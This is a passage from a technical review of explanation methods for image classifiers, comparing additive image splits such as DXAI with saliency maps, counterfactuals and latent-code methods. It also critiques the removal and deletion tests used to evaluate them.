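Baumgartner and colleagues trained VA-GAN for about 24 hours, or 86,400 seconds. If each explanation then saves one second, it takes 86,400 images to make up the training time. If the alternative is RISE and a generator takes 0.1 seconds, each explanation saves 9.9 seconds, and about 8,700 images are enough. A generator may not save any time compared with Grad-CAM. DXAI's largest test set has 20,696 images, so saving one second on each would save less than six hours in total.

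These figures are only a rough guide, since the 24 hours were for three-dimensional brain scans on an older graphics card. The main benefit of training generators is an x_rel that a person can recognise, which gradient descent on a single photograph did not produce. Speed is a weak reason to train them.

### When the classifier changes

Grad-CAM and RISE can explain a retrained classifier immediately, but DXAI needs new generators first. If a hospital retrained its classifier every week, training the generators took 24 hours each time, and DXAI saved one second per image, the hospital would have to explain 86,400 images a week, or one every seven seconds, to make up for the training time.

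If the hospital kept the old generators, they would still produce a plausible split. The new classifier would supply the predicted class, but x_rel would show the evidence the old classifier used. Kadar and Gilboa trained separate generators for ResNet-18 and for their simpler network. Subtracting x_rel lowered a network's accuracy faster when the generators had learned from that network.

Training new generators can also change the split for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Kadar and Gilboa trained DXAI from three different random starts and got slightly different class-relevant parts. So a small change in x_rel after a classifier update is not good evidence that the classifier now uses different features.

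VA-GAN and CD-VAE are unaffected by an update to the hospital's classifier, because they never used it. They could still need retraining if a new scanner produced different-looking images.

### Training a copy of the classifier

A user can apply DXAI to a classifier that returns only outputs by training a copy of it. The user sends the classifier many images, records its probabilities and trains a second network to reproduce them. The user knows the copy's weights, so DXAI can differentiate it and produce the usual additive split.

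DXAI's discriminator is already nearly a copy of the classifier, and the agreement loss that trains it to match needs only the classifier's probabilities. The classification loss could then use the discriminator instead of the classifier.

A copy can match the original classifier's outputs while using different parts of the input. The network in *AttributionLab*, for example, did not use the informative objects in the centre of each image. A copy that used only those objects could match that network's outputs on every training image and lead to the opposite split. Also sending the original classifier altered images, such as ones with the central objects erased, would reveal the difference.

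The user can easily check a finished split by sending x_irr to the original classifier and seeing whether the probabilities are close to 1/c. If they are, x_irr is neutral for that classifier, but the copy may still have caused the generators to remove more than necessary.

For each image it explains, LIME approximates the classifier with a much simpler model, usually a linear one. This model gives each superpixel a weight, and the weights form a saliency map. Chockler and colleagues note that LIME does not refine the superpixels, so superpixels that are too large bring irrelevant pixels into the explanation.

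### Estimating gradients from outputs

Another approach is to estimate the classifier's gradient by changing the input and comparing the outputs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation*, add random noise z to many copies of an image and calculate

estimated gradient = (1/(nσ²)) Σ f(x + z_i) z_i,

where f is the class score, n the number of copies and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Suppose that adding 0.1 to a single pixel gives a score of 0.62 and subtracting 0.1 gives 0.58. With σ = 0.1, the estimate is (0.062 − 0.058)/0.02 = 0.2, which is the slope between the two points.

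A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and the noise changes all of them at once, so the effect of any one value is hard to detect. Zhang and colleagues compared their estimate with the true gradient using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was 0.114 with 10,000 noisy copies and 0.205 with 100,000. Adding noise to only a small block of the image at a time raised it to 0.385.

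Even these rough estimates produced good saliency maps. Zhang and colleagues tested the maps on ResNet-18 by deleting pixels in the order of importance given by integrated gradients. The score (lower is better) was 10.3 with estimated gradients and 11.9 with true ones. They suggest that the added noise helps by smoothing the gradient. But a map can score well on this test without an accurate gradient.

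Training DXAI this way could take a lot of computation. Even in a shortened comparison of different numbers of branches, Kadar and Gilboa trained for 150,000 steps. With 10,000 copies per image, that many steps would require 1.5 billion classifications even with one image per step. Fewer copies might be enough, since random errors partly average out over many steps.

### Using a diffusion model to choose the changes

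Random noise also produces images unlike any photograph. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI*, use a diffusion model to make more realistic changes. Their method, FreeMCG, works in three steps:

1. It adds noise to the input, and the diffusion model estimates the clean image in one pass. Repeating this with different noise gives many variants. For a saliency map, the method makes 100 variants at each of seven noise levels, or 700 in total.
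2. The classifier scores every variant.
3. The method calculates how each pixel varies together with the class scores.

The formula for K variants is

g = (1/K) Σ (x_k − x̄) [(f(x_k) − f̄) · (e_c − p)].

Here x̄ is the average variant, f(x_k) is the list of class scores for variant k, and f̄ is the average of these lists. The last factor, e_c − p, weights each class, where e_c is 1 for the target class and 0 for the others, and p is the classifier's list of class probabilities. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and the target is the second class, the weights are −0.7, 0.9, −0.1 and −0.1. Changes that raise the second class's score and lower the first's therefore count most.

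(A service that returns all the probabilities is enough. Their logarithms differ from the scores by the same amount for every class, and this amount cancels because the weights add up to zero.)

Kim and colleagues prove that, when the variants are close together, this calculation approximates the true gradient multiplied by the covariance of the variants. Multiplying by the covariance strengthens directions in which the variants differ and suppresses those in which they do not. If the variants are realistic, the result should point towards realistic changes.

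The two-pixel example shows why this can help. The classifier's gradient is (1, −1), which includes the suppressor. If the label value y and the lighting e vary independently across the variants, the covariance of the pixels with the output is proportional to (1, 0). This is the pattern Haufe and colleagues describe, and their formula has the same covariance in its numerator. If the two pixels instead varied independently of each other by the same amount, the covariance would be proportional to (1, −1), like the gradient. The benefit therefore depends on whether the diffusion model's variants differ from one another as real images do.

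To make a saliency map, Kim and colleagues average g over the colour channels and take absolute values. This removes colour and sign, so the map isn't an additive split. To change an image towards another class, they step repeatedly along g, with a second term that pulls the result back towards the input. For photographs, they combine these steps with the diffusion model's usual denoising.

They tested this on 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet class, with a ResNet-50 classifier. The target for each photograph was a class closely related to its own. They compared the results with those of two methods, DVCE and LDCE, that also use diffusion models but have access to the true gradient. People rated the results on a five-point scale.

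| Measure | FreeMCG | DVCE | LDCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| classified as the target class | 51.5% | 85.8% | 61.7% |
| visible change towards the target | 3.74 | 2.38 | 2.59 |
| similarity to the input | 3.52 | 3.26 | 2.87 |
| realism | 3.13 | 2.77 | 2.59 |

People preferred FreeMCG's images on all three ratings, but the classifier put nearly half of them outside the target class. Kim and colleagues argue that the competing methods often fool the classifier without meaningfully changing the image. That criticism is fair, but an image that fails to change the decision is also weak evidence about what the decision depends on. The comparison also put DVCE at a disadvantage, because Kim and colleagues left out the version that uses a second classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks.

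On chest X-rays, FreeMCG changed 99.2% of diseased scans into scans that the classifier called normal, compared with 97.9% for DVCE. FreeMCG's changes were larger, with an average straight-line distance of 1,367 against 526. When it removed an enlarged heart from one scan, it also made the ribs more distinct. Kim and colleagues conclude that the classifier associates visible ribs with healthy scans, although the diffusion model might also have contributed.

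Subtracting a changed image from the original gives two parts that add up to the input, but the changed image is meant to belong to another class, not to be neutral. A small modification, replacing e_c with 1/c for every class, would aim for neutrality. For the probabilities above, the weights would become −0.45, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, which lower the first class and raise the others equally. This would give an additive split in DXAI's sense without access to the classifier's gradients. Kim and colleagues tested only single classes as targets.

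FreeMCG still depends on a diffusion model that was trained with gradients. But that training needs neither labels nor the classifier being explained, so the same diffusion model can be reused for every new version of the classifier.

### Searching for sufficient pixels

Some services return only the most likely class, with no probabilities. ReX, the method of Chockler and colleagues, can still explain their classifications. It looks for a small set of pixels that is enough for the classifier to return the original class when every other pixel is set to a fixed value.

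ReX first divides the image at random into four rectangles and tests their combinations. If one rectangle is sufficient alone, its responsibility is 1. If two are sufficient only together, each gets 0.5. ReX then divides the responsible rectangles further, while keeping visible any others they depend on. It stops when a piece has fewer than 10 pixels or when all four pieces have the same responsibility.

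The result depends on the random divisions, so ReX repeats the process 20 times and averages the responsibilities. It then adds pixels to a masked image, starting with the most responsible, until the classifier returns the original class. The search takes about 4 seconds and the whole procedure about 6.

For ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, ReX's sufficient sets covered 3.3% of the image on average. When Chockler and colleagues applied the same final step to the other methods' maps, the sets covered 4.9% with Grad-CAM, 6.5% with LIME and 41% with integrated gradients. For a vision transformer, a different type of network, ReX's sets covered 16.9%.

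ReX gives an additive split in the arithmetic sense, because the selected pixels and the remaining ones add up to the image. But each pixel goes entirely into one part, so for a red pepper, x_rel would contain the shading of the selected pixels as well as their redness.

The remainder, x_irr, can also contain plenty of class evidence, because ReX requires x_rel to be sufficient but does not require x_irr to be neutral. Chockler and colleagues found four separate sets of pixels in one photograph of a starfish, each sufficient for the classifier to recognise the starfish. Putting one set in x_rel would leave the other three in x_irr.

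## What do the splits show that saliency maps do not?

A split gives the viewer two colour pictures at the same resolution as the input. For a photograph of a woman, DXAI's x_rel typically shows details such as red lips and the texture of the hair, while Grad-CAM marks only a coarse region. (High resolution isn't unique to splits, since integrated gradients also gives every pixel its own number.)

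Saliency maps have no counterpart to the class-irrelevant part, x_irr, which can show a difference between classifiers that a map would not. On the peppers, Kadar and Gilboa got a visibly different x_irr for ResNet-18 than for DXAI's discriminator, while a map that marks the whole pepper could look the same for both.

Unlike a split, a saliency map ranks pixels by their importance to the classifier's decision. The values in x_rel are amounts of colour, not effects on the classifier's score. If x_rel is 0.4 across a patch of a cat's fur and 0.1 along a whisker, the whisker might still matter more to the decision. With integrated gradients, the values add up to the difference in score between the image and a reference image, so a viewer can work out how much of that difference came from the ears. Murphy and Shrestha (2026) call this property completeness in *Attribution via Distributional Paths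 for Information Revelation*. A negative value in such a map marks evidence against the class, whereas a negative value in x_rel only means that the pixel is darker than in x_irr.

### The removal curve

Kadar and Gilboa list the missing ranking as a limitation of DXAI, partly because the usual test of a saliency map depends on one. They devised another test, in which they subtract a growing fraction of x_rel and give the classifier the image

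x − β·x_rel

for β = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The removal curve plots the classifier's accuracy against β. The area under it is roughly the average accuracy along the way, so a lower area means that the classifier fails sooner.

DXAI's areas on five datasets were between 0.542 and 0.754. The splits Kadar and Gilboa made by weighting the pixels with saliency maps all had areas of 0.828 or more.

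Much of this gap could come from the conversion. The weights come from dividing each map by its largest value, so one very high pixel makes all the other weights small. If a typical pixel has a weight of 0.05, it keeps 95% of its value even at β = 1. The classifier then receives nearly the same image at every β, so its accuracy hardly falls, however good the map is.

Kadar and Gilboa's results support this suspicion. On the faces and the brain scans, random weights gave a lower area under the removal curve than every saliency method, even though they contain no information about the classifier. If the weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they remove half of a pixel's value on average and leave a grainy pattern. A low area therefore seems to reflect, at least in part, how much a method removes or how badly it damages the image.

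The two-pixel example shows a more basic problem. The classifier's decision changes when its output crosses zero. If x_irr is exactly neutral, the output reaches zero only at β = 1, so the decision stays correct until then.

| x_rel for the input (3, 2) | Output at β | Decision changes at | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| true evidence, (1, 0) | 1 − β | β = 1 | about 1 |
| nearest neutral image, (0.5, −0.5) | 1 − β | β = 1 | about 1 |
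| translation to class −1, (2, 0) | 1 − 2β | β = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| twice the nearest neutral change, (1, −1) | 1 − 2β | β = 0.5 | 0.5 |

A split that meets DXAI's definition perfectly gets about the same area as one that removes nothing. To score well, a split has to push x_irr past the neutral point. In a linear model with two classes, an area of 0.542 would mean that x_rel was about 1.8 times as long as needed to make x_irr neutral. Deep networks aren't linear, so this is only a rough guide, but DXAI's low areas are hard to explain without some overshoot. The measure D, which Kadar and Gilboa minimised on single images, would be a better score because it is zero when x_irr is neutral and rises on either side.

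The main table and pictures are for DXAI's own discriminator, whose outputs the generators were trained to change. The saliency methods had no such training. Kadar and Gilboa report similar trends for ResNet-18 and their simpler network, but the classification loss trains the generators to change those networks' outputs too. A low area shows that this training worked, but it is weaker evidence that x_rel contains the features the classifier relies on, because an adversarial pattern could also produce a low area.

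A fairer test would use every method to explain a classifier trained separately from DXAI, and would rescale each method's x_rel to the same length. It would include random changes of that length as a control. It would also check whether x_irr still contains class information by training a new classifier on it, as Yang and colleagues did for CD-VAE.

Matching the lengths still wouldn't be enough. Shortening the change (2, 0) to the length of (1, −1) gives (1.41, 0), which changes the decision at β = 0.71 instead of 0.5. The change that involves the suppressor still scores better, even though pixel 2 is unrelated to the class. Finding out which x_rel is right requires images for which the right answer is known.

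### Does a split fit its classifier?

An explanation of a classifier should depend on that classifier. Kadar and Gilboa trained DXAI separately for ResNet-18 and their simpler network, then measured removal curves for both sets of splits on both networks. On the animal photographs, the area under the curve for the ResNet-18 splits was 0.61 on ResNet-18 and 0.871 on the simpler network. The simpler network classified 90.6% of the original photographs correctly, so subtracting the evidence found for ResNet-18 barely affected it.

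An earlier version of the preprint has results for three datasets. Within each row of the table below, the tested network is the same and only the splits change. This is cleaner than comparing across the two networks, because they differ in accuracy.

| Images | Network tested | Area, splits made for this network | Area, splits made for the other network |
|---|---|---|---|
| aerial photographs | ResNet-18 | 0.793 | 0.914 |
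| aerial photographs | simpler network | 0.729 | 0.903 |
| animals | ResNet-18 | 0.737 | 0.865 |
| animals | simpler network | 0.623 | 0.759 |
| faces | ResNet-18 | 0.616 | 0.690 |
| faces | simpler network | 0.609 | 0.707 |

The matching splits had the lower area every time, so the splits clearly depend on the classifier, but how strongly is less clear. In the earlier version, the splits made for ResNet-18 on animals scored 0.737 on ResNet-18 and 0.759 on the simpler network, a gap of 0.022. In the later version, the gap was 0.261.

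A large gap is also ambiguous, because the removal curve can't distinguish between two explanations for it. Both networks are accurate on these photographs, so losing a cat's ears, eyes and fur pattern would probably hurt both. If subtracting x_rel ruins one network's accuracy and leaves the other's almost intact, the networks may rely on different features, or the generators may have found changes that fool only the network they trained with, as adversarial attacks often do.

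Kadar and Gilboa also measured how much DXAI's explanations varied between the three random starts, relative to the explanations' range of values. The variation fell during training and ended up smaller than for two saliency methods, Grad-CAM and internal influence.

But for those two methods, the variation came from computing the map at three successive layers of the classifier. The comparison is therefore between random variation in DXAI and variation due to the user's choice of layer in the others. Someone who always uses the same layer gets the same Grad-CAM map each time.

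### Deleting pixels from brain scans

The usual test of a saliency map is deletion. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes this as deleting pixels in decreasing order of importance and measuring how quickly the prediction falls. The test needs no correct answer to compare with, so it is easy to run on any dataset.

Kadar and Gilboa ran this test on the BraTS dataset of brain scans, which they divided into images with and without a tumour. They used the size of each pixel's value in x_rel as its importance, because tumours are often bright in these scans. They deleted up to 20% of the pixels. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.125 for DXAI and between 0.156 and 0.192 for six saliency methods. If the area covers only the range from 0 to 20%, it can't exceed 0.2, and the scores of 0.125 and 0.156 correspond to average accuracies of about 63% and 78%.

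This comparison is fairer to the maps because it treats them as the rankings they are. However, ranking pixels by their values in x_rel makes sense only where lighter pixels decide the class, and Kadar and Gilboa recommend it only for such cases. A useful control would be to delete pixels in order of their brightness in the original scan. If that did equally well, the test would mostly have measured how bright tumours are.

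Recent work gives further reasons for caution about deletion scores:

- *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the scores are unstable when one changes the value that replaces the deleted pixels. Replacements that keep the image natural also remove less of the information.
- *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) points to a 2023 framework, EvalAttAI, in which methods that did well on deletion did poorly on insertion, the reverse test that adds important pixels to a blank or blurred image.
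- *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) describes maps in which between 6% and 50% of the pixels had an importance of exactly zero. Once a test has deleted all the others, the order of the remaining pixels is arbitrary. DXAI could have the same problem on brain scans, where x_rel should be close to zero outside the tumour.

Even the ranking of the methods can depend on how the test treats the sign of an attribution. Murphy and Shrestha scored methods on 1,000 photographs by insertion score minus deletion score, so higher was better. When they ranked pixels by the size of their attribution, ignoring its sign, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored 0.165 and integrated gradients scored 0.080. When they counted only positive attributions, SmoothGrad scored 0.020 and integrated gradients scored 0.076.

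Murphy and Shrestha compared their method with seven other saliency methods, but not with any method that splits the input. No independent evaluation from 2025 or 2026 seems to have included DXAI, so how it compares with current saliency methods is unknown.

### Removing pixels and filling them in

Deletion is a problem partly because a grey or black patch makes an image unnatural. An alternative is to fill the hole with an inpainter, a generative model that produces plausible content based on the surrounding pixels.

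Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, tested how well this removes an object. They replaced the bird in each of 1,000 photographs in four ways and gave the results to a classifier that had recognised 92.3% of the originals.

| What replaced the bird | Photographs still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| a blurred copy of the bird | 26.4% |
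| grey | 13.3% |
| content from the inpainter | 8.9% |
| random noise | 4.4% |

A blurred bird is often still recognisable, and the inpainter removes more of the evidence than blurring does. But noise gave the lowest accuracy, even though the bird's outline remained visible. Low accuracy can mean that the evidence is gone or that the classifier can't handle the image, and the random weights in DXAI's test may have done well for the second reason.

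Agarwal and Nguyen also show that unnatural images can be misleading. When LIME greyed out the background in a photograph of a freight car, the probability of the correct class fell from 0.832 to 0.003, even though the freight car was still there. Across 100,000 of LIME's greyed-out images, the classifier assigned about a fifth to just three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and a type of mushroom.

Adding an inpainter to three saliency methods lowered (improved) their deletion scores on ImageNet. The score fell from 0.200 to 0.177 for a sliding patch, from 0.136 to 0.117 for LIME, and from 0.153 to 0.131 for a method that searches for the smallest region whose removal changes the decision. Random maps scored 0.208. With the inpainter, the maps also changed less when settings such as the patch size varied.

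*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) had already introduced FIDO, a saliency method built around an inpainter. FIDO gives every pixel a probability and draws many masks from these probabilities. Each mask keeps some pixels and removes the rest, the inpainter fills the gaps, and the classifier scores the result. FIDO then adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent. The whole method takes about a minute per image.

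FIDO can search for the smallest region whose removal lowers the score or for the smallest region that is enough to preserve it. Chang and colleagues preferred the second search because the first produced more artefacts, which they compare to adversarial examples. Agarwal and Nguyen preferred removal because they found that an inpainter given only a bird puts feathers and beaks into the background. Their removal method scored 0.131 on deletion, against 0.164 for FIDO.

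Infilling can also produce a split. If z is 1 for a pixel that the mask keeps and 0 for one that it removes, and x̂ is the generated content, then

x_irr = z·x + (1 − z)·x̂ and x_rel = (1 − z)·(x − x̂).

Inpainting also gives parts that add up to x, and it would be a much stronger baseline for DXAI than multiplying pixels by weights. For cars in aerial photographs, inpainting and DXAI should roughly agree. The inpainter replaces the car with road, so x_rel is the difference between the car and the road.

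A mask and a sum would split an image of peppers differently, because a mask, like ReX, selects whole pixels. If the mask removes part of a red pepper, the inpainter will probably fill the gap with more red pepper. If it removes the whole pepper, the inpainter fills the gap with background, and x_rel contains the pepper's shape and shading, which a sum can leave in x_irr. For photographs with noise in every pixel, the mask would have to cover the whole image, leaving the inpainter nothing to work from.

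One advantage of the mask is that the generated content depends only on the pixels the mask keeps, so it cannot copy class evidence from the removed pixels. The shape of the hole might still reveal the class, however. DXAI's shared branches lack this safeguard because they receive the whole photograph.

### Suppressors in saliency maps

Infilling reduces the importance given to suppressor variables but does not eliminate it. For the input (3, 2) in the two-pixel example, an ideal inpainter that fills in pixel 1 from pixel 2 returns 3 or 1 with equal probability, so the classifier chooses each class half the time. If the inpainter fills in pixel 2 from pixel 1, it returns 2 with probability 0.88 and 4 with probability 0.12. The classifier then chooses class +1 only 88% of the time instead of always, so pixel 2 gets some importance although it is unrelated to the class.

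Most saliency methods have this problem. Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for what common methods return on their version of the example.

| Give the suppressor importance | Give it none |
|---|---|
| the gradient | the pattern |
| LIME | PatternNet and PatternAttribution |
| SHAP, an approximation of Shapley values | Shapley values based on explained variance |
| integrated gradients | FIRM |
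| layer-wise relevance propagation | M-plots |

(The explained-variance version passes only if it uses a single model. If one trains a separate model for each set of features, it fails too.)

FIRM and M-plots use the classifier's average output for each value of a feature. In the two-pixel example, that average is 0 for every value of pixel 2, so pixel 2 gets no importance. The methods in the right-hand column all use training-data statistics, while most of those in the left-hand column use only the model. Using the data's correlations isn't sufficient, though, because one version of SHAP does so and still assigns importance to the suppressor.

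Deletion tests also give good scores to maps that highlight suppressors such as pixel 2. Replacing pixel 2 with its average of 2 in every image changes the classifier's output to y + e − 2 and lowers its accuracy from 100% to 84%, so the test counts the pixel as important. Wilming and colleagues show that this happens whenever the noise in the two pixels is correlated. A good deletion score, including DXAI's on brain scans, is therefore not evidence that an explanation leaves out suppressors.

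Haufe and colleagues (2024, revised 2026) argue that these failures arise because researchers who develop explanation methods typically design an algorithm and show that its output looks useful, without defining what a correct output would be. They want researchers to establish what users need to know, state it as a formal problem, and then check the method by proof and on data with known answers. One requirement they propose is the statistical association property, under which a method may assign importance to a feature only if that feature is statistically related to the label.

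DXAI partly meets this demand because Kadar and Gilboa state a formal problem. But solutions to that problem can violate the property, as the nearest neutral image does when it changes pixel 2. DXAI's trained generators only approximate a solution, so the formulas can't predict whether its actual splits would include suppressors.

Experiments could answer this, but nobody seems to have published a test of VA-GAN, CD-VAE or DXAI on data designed to contain suppressors. Of the splits discussed here, only PatternNet has been tested this way, and Gjølbye and colleagues report weaknesses in it.

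VA-GAN's test with synthetic squares comes close to testing this by accident. The blurred noise in those images makes neighbouring pixels correlated, so a pixel just outside a square could help a classifier cancel the noise inside it, like pixel 2 in the example. VA-GAN's correlation of 0.94 with the true map suggests that it gave such pixels little weight. But the squares may have been bright enough that cancelling the noise hardly helped, and the experiment did not measure how much it helped.

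DXAI could be tested on existing synthetic datasets, mentioned by Haufe and colleagues, in which the colour of certain object parts defines the class. If a neutral-coloured copy of each image served as the true x_irr, the difference between the image and its copy would be the true x_rel. Varying the lighting in the same way for every class could add a suppressor. This would test DXAI on colour, where the case against saliency maps is strongest, and directly measure how much of DXAI's x_rel is evidence for the class.

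## How does a split differ from a counterfactual explanation?

A counterfactual explanation shows how an image would have to change for the classifier to choose another class. In an example from *Explaining in Style* (2021), enlarging the pupils in a photograph of a cat would lower the probability of "cat" by 10%. A split compares the image with a neutral one instead of a particular second class, so it shows what makes the image a cat rather than nothing in particular, but not what would make it a dog.

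For example, the answers can differ in whether a pixel on a red pepper changes to the matching pixel on a yellow pepper, a green pepper or the neutral grey pepper.

| Question about the red pixel (200, 40, 30) | Changed pixel | Input minus changed pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Why red and not yellow? | (130, 120, 20) | (70, −80, 10) |
| Why red and not green? | (60, 150, 60) | (140, −110, −30) |
| Why red rather than neutral? | (90, 90, 90) | (110, −50, −60) |

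The red pixel has 10 more blue than the yellow one and 30 less than the green one, so whether blue counts for or against red depends on which pixel the red one is compared with. With c classes, each input has c − 1 such differences, one for each other class, but only one split for a given neutral image.

Some methods also need more training as the number of classes grows. *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) trains generators to turn chest X-rays with signs of pneumonia into healthy ones and vice versa. It needs a separate model for every pair of classes, so four colours of pepper would require six models and 100 classes would require 4,950.

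Having several differences is useful when the user has an alternative in mind. Mertes and colleagues cite research that found people rarely ask just why something happened, and usually ask why it happened instead of something else. A doctor deciding between two diagnoses wants that contrast. But someone who wants to know how a classifier of 100 species recognises foxes would have to look through 99 differences, so a single split is more practical.

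With two classes, the two explanations can be nearly the same. If a classifier distinguishes only red and yellow peppers, the neutral pixel might be the orange halfway between them, (165, 80, 25). Then x_rel is (35, −40, 5), which is half the difference between red and yellow. A counterfactual shows the full difference, so it has the same pattern at twice the strength. DXAI's x_irr tends to go past neutral towards the other class, which makes the two explanations even more similar.

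Counterfactuals are easier to check for realism than splits are. Photographs of yellow peppers exist, so a discriminator can learn what a realistic one looks like, but there are no photographs of an animal that is equally cat, dog and fox. A realistic counterfactual can still be wrong. In the two-pixel example, the nearest realistic image of the other class also changed the suppressor.

### Subtracting a counterfactual from the input

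Any counterfactual x_cf gives an additive split if one sets x_irr = x_cf and x_rel = x − x_cf. As with VA-GAN and FreeMCG, x_irr then belongs to another class instead of being neutral.

Changing the target probabilities would fix this. Mertes and colleagues train their generators with targets of 0 and 1, to make the classifier certain of the other class. They note that targets such as 0.49 and 0.51 would keep the counterfactual close to the decision boundary, although they did not test this thoroughly. Setting both targets to 0.5 would train the generators to produce a neutral image, as DXAI does.

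Kadar and Gilboa doubt that counterfactuals can easily be turned into a map that clearly highlights the differences. One reason is that generators reproduce images imperfectly. If x̂ is the generator's reconstruction of the input in its own class, the difference has two components:

x − x_cf = (x − x̂) + (x̂ − x_cf).

The first component is reconstruction error and has nothing to do with the class. Subtracting the counterfactual from the reconstruction x̂ removes this error, but the two parts then add up to x̂, not x.

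Unrelated changes are harder to remove because they are in the second component. If a generator moves a cat's head by two pixels while making it look like a dog's, outlines appear all over the difference image. The generator may also change the background if cats and dogs tend to have different backgrounds in the training photographs. That change belongs in an explanation of the classifier only if the classifier uses the background.

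Copying pixels avoids reconstruction error. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) includes a simple baseline that copies the decisive region from the closest positive training image into the original. The result differs from the original only inside that region, but the difference there mixes the signs of disease with any other differences between the two patients.

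### Separating the class in a code

ICAM separates class information in the generator's latent code instead of in the pixels. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed the idea further in *Accurate Explanation Model for Image Classifiers using Class Association Embedding*.

In class association embedding, an encoder turns an image into a class code k of 8 numbers and an individual code s of 256 × 64 × 64 numbers. A decoder turns the pair back into an image. For a face, k should hold features such as a moustache or lipstick, and s should hold the outline of the face, the glasses and the background.

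Training uses pairs of images from different classes. For a healthy retina A and a diseased retina B, it works as follows:

1. The encoder produces the codes (k_A, s_A) and (k_B, s_B).
2. The method swaps the class codes, and the decoder produces one image from (k_B, s_A) and another from (k_A, s_B). The first should look like retina A with the disease and the second like retina B without it.
3. The encoder processes both new images, the method swaps the class codes back, and the decoder should reproduce the two originals.

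A discriminator checks whether the swapped images look real, and a classifier checks whether they have the intended class. If s_B still contained signs of the disease, the image generated from (k_A, s_B) would show features of both classes, and one of the two networks would probably detect this. Training pairs each image with many others, so class information that stays in the individual code keeps causing errors. The reconstruction losses, weighted ten times as heavily as the others, then force that information into the class code.

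A further loss requires the encoder to recover the same individual code from a swapped image. Without it, s_B could still encode a lesion that the decoder leaves out when given a healthy class code. The loss ensures that s_B can hold only what is still detectable in the healthy version of the image.

These requirements conflict when a lesion has a complicated shape. Swapping back must restore the lesion's position and outline. Those details have to fit into the 8 numbers of the class code or remain in the healthy version as traces too faint for a person to see. The individual code has plenty of room for these details, since it contains over a million numbers, while a colour image of the size used here contains only 196,608.

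### Which classifier the codes describe

Xie and colleagues write that their method needs only images and the classifier's output for each. If so, the part of the discriminator that recognises classes learns to imitate the classifier from these pairs, and it may use different features from the ones the classifier uses.

The target classifier can also take over this role directly. The encoder and decoder then learn from its outputs on the swapped images, which requires access to the classifier's gradients.

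To explain a new image, the method keeps the individual code fixed and moves the class code in a straight line towards the other class. The decoder produces an image at each step until the classifier changes its decision. The saliency map is the sum of the differences between successive images, each weighted by how much the classifier's probability changed.

For example, suppose a pixel changes by 10 in a step that moves the probability by 0.02, and by 5 in a step that moves it by 0.60. The weighted sum is 0.2 + 3.0 = 3.2, and nearly all of it comes from the second step. This discounts changes that the classifier ignores, but the result is no longer a difference between two images, so it can't be used as x_rel. (For a straight path, Xie and colleagues often just subtract the last image from the original, which does give an additive split.)

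With two classes, the same path could also produce a neutral image. If the probability changes continuously from one class to the other, as it did in Xie and colleagues' example, some image along the way must get 0.5 for each class. They continue to the other class, but stopping at that image and subtracting it from the input would give a split by DXAI's definition.

### What the swapping experiments found

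Xie and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-50 classifier, using retinal scans, two sets of brain scans, chest X-rays and faces. They swapped class codes between test images of different classes and counted how often the classifier assigned the new image to the intended class. They also trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to predict the class from the class code alone. They compared their class codes with ICAM-reg's attribute codes.

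| Images | Successful swaps, new method | Successful swaps, ICAM-reg | Class predicted from code, new method | Class predicted from code, ICAM-reg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| retinal scans | 92.3% | 60.0% | 95.6% | 59.6% |
| brain scans, first set | 88.8% | 37.3% | 97.0% | 84.3% |
| brain scans, second set | 91.8% | 15.7% | 97.4% | 95.8% |
| chest X-rays | 91.8% | 38.0% | 90.9% | 88.6% |
| faces | 98.5% | 82.2% | 96.4% | 88.0% |

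Swapping codes between images is a more informative test than predicting the class from the codes. On the second set of brain scans, ICAM-reg's code predicted the class almost as well as the new method's code, but swapping it changed the classifier's decision in only 15.7% of cases. A code can therefore contain information about the class without controlling the classifier's decision.

The classifier's prediction followed the class code rather than the individual code in about nine in ten swapped images or more. This is much better than CD-VAE's result on Restricted ImageNet, where an ordinary classifier still recognised most images from x_irr. But Xie and colleagues don't report training a new classifier on the individual codes, the test that revealed the leakage in CD-VAE. The individual codes could therefore still contain class information that the ResNet-50 doesn't use.

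They also compared saliency maps by covering the most important pixels with random values and measuring the average fall in the probability of the true class. Their maps caused the largest fall on all five datasets, ahead of nine other methods. The lead was usually small, ranging from 0.917 against 0.912 for the next best method on chest X-rays to 0.571 against 0.513 for LIME on retinal scans. This comparison has the same weaknesses as other deletion tests.

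In one retinal scan in Xie and colleagues' paper, LIME marked a region outside the tissue. Covering that region lowered the classifier's probability, though not enough to change the decision. Xie and colleagues call the region a false positive, but whether it is one depends on what the explanation is for. It is one if the map should show the disease, but a classifier that reacts to an area without tissue has a fault that its user would want to know about. The drop in probability may also be an effect of the unnatural patch that covered the region. A method that changes scans only in ways that resemble real differences between the classes is unlikely to find such a fault.

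Producing a map took 25 milliseconds, compared with 114 milliseconds for their implementation of Grad-CAM and 18.9 seconds for LIME. Training took 2.6 to 18.7 hours, depending on the dataset.

### Changing one attribute at a time

Two earlier methods divided a code according to its effect on the classifier. In *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020) trained a generative model to represent the data faithfully and to give part of its code a large causal influence on the classifier's output. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) illustrates this with a classifier that recognises colours. Changing the part of the code called α changes an object's colour and therefore the output, while changing the part called β changes the object's shape but not the output. α and β correspond to x_rel and x_irr, but they are settings of a generator,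 not pictures. The method requires the classifier's probabilities and a gradient.

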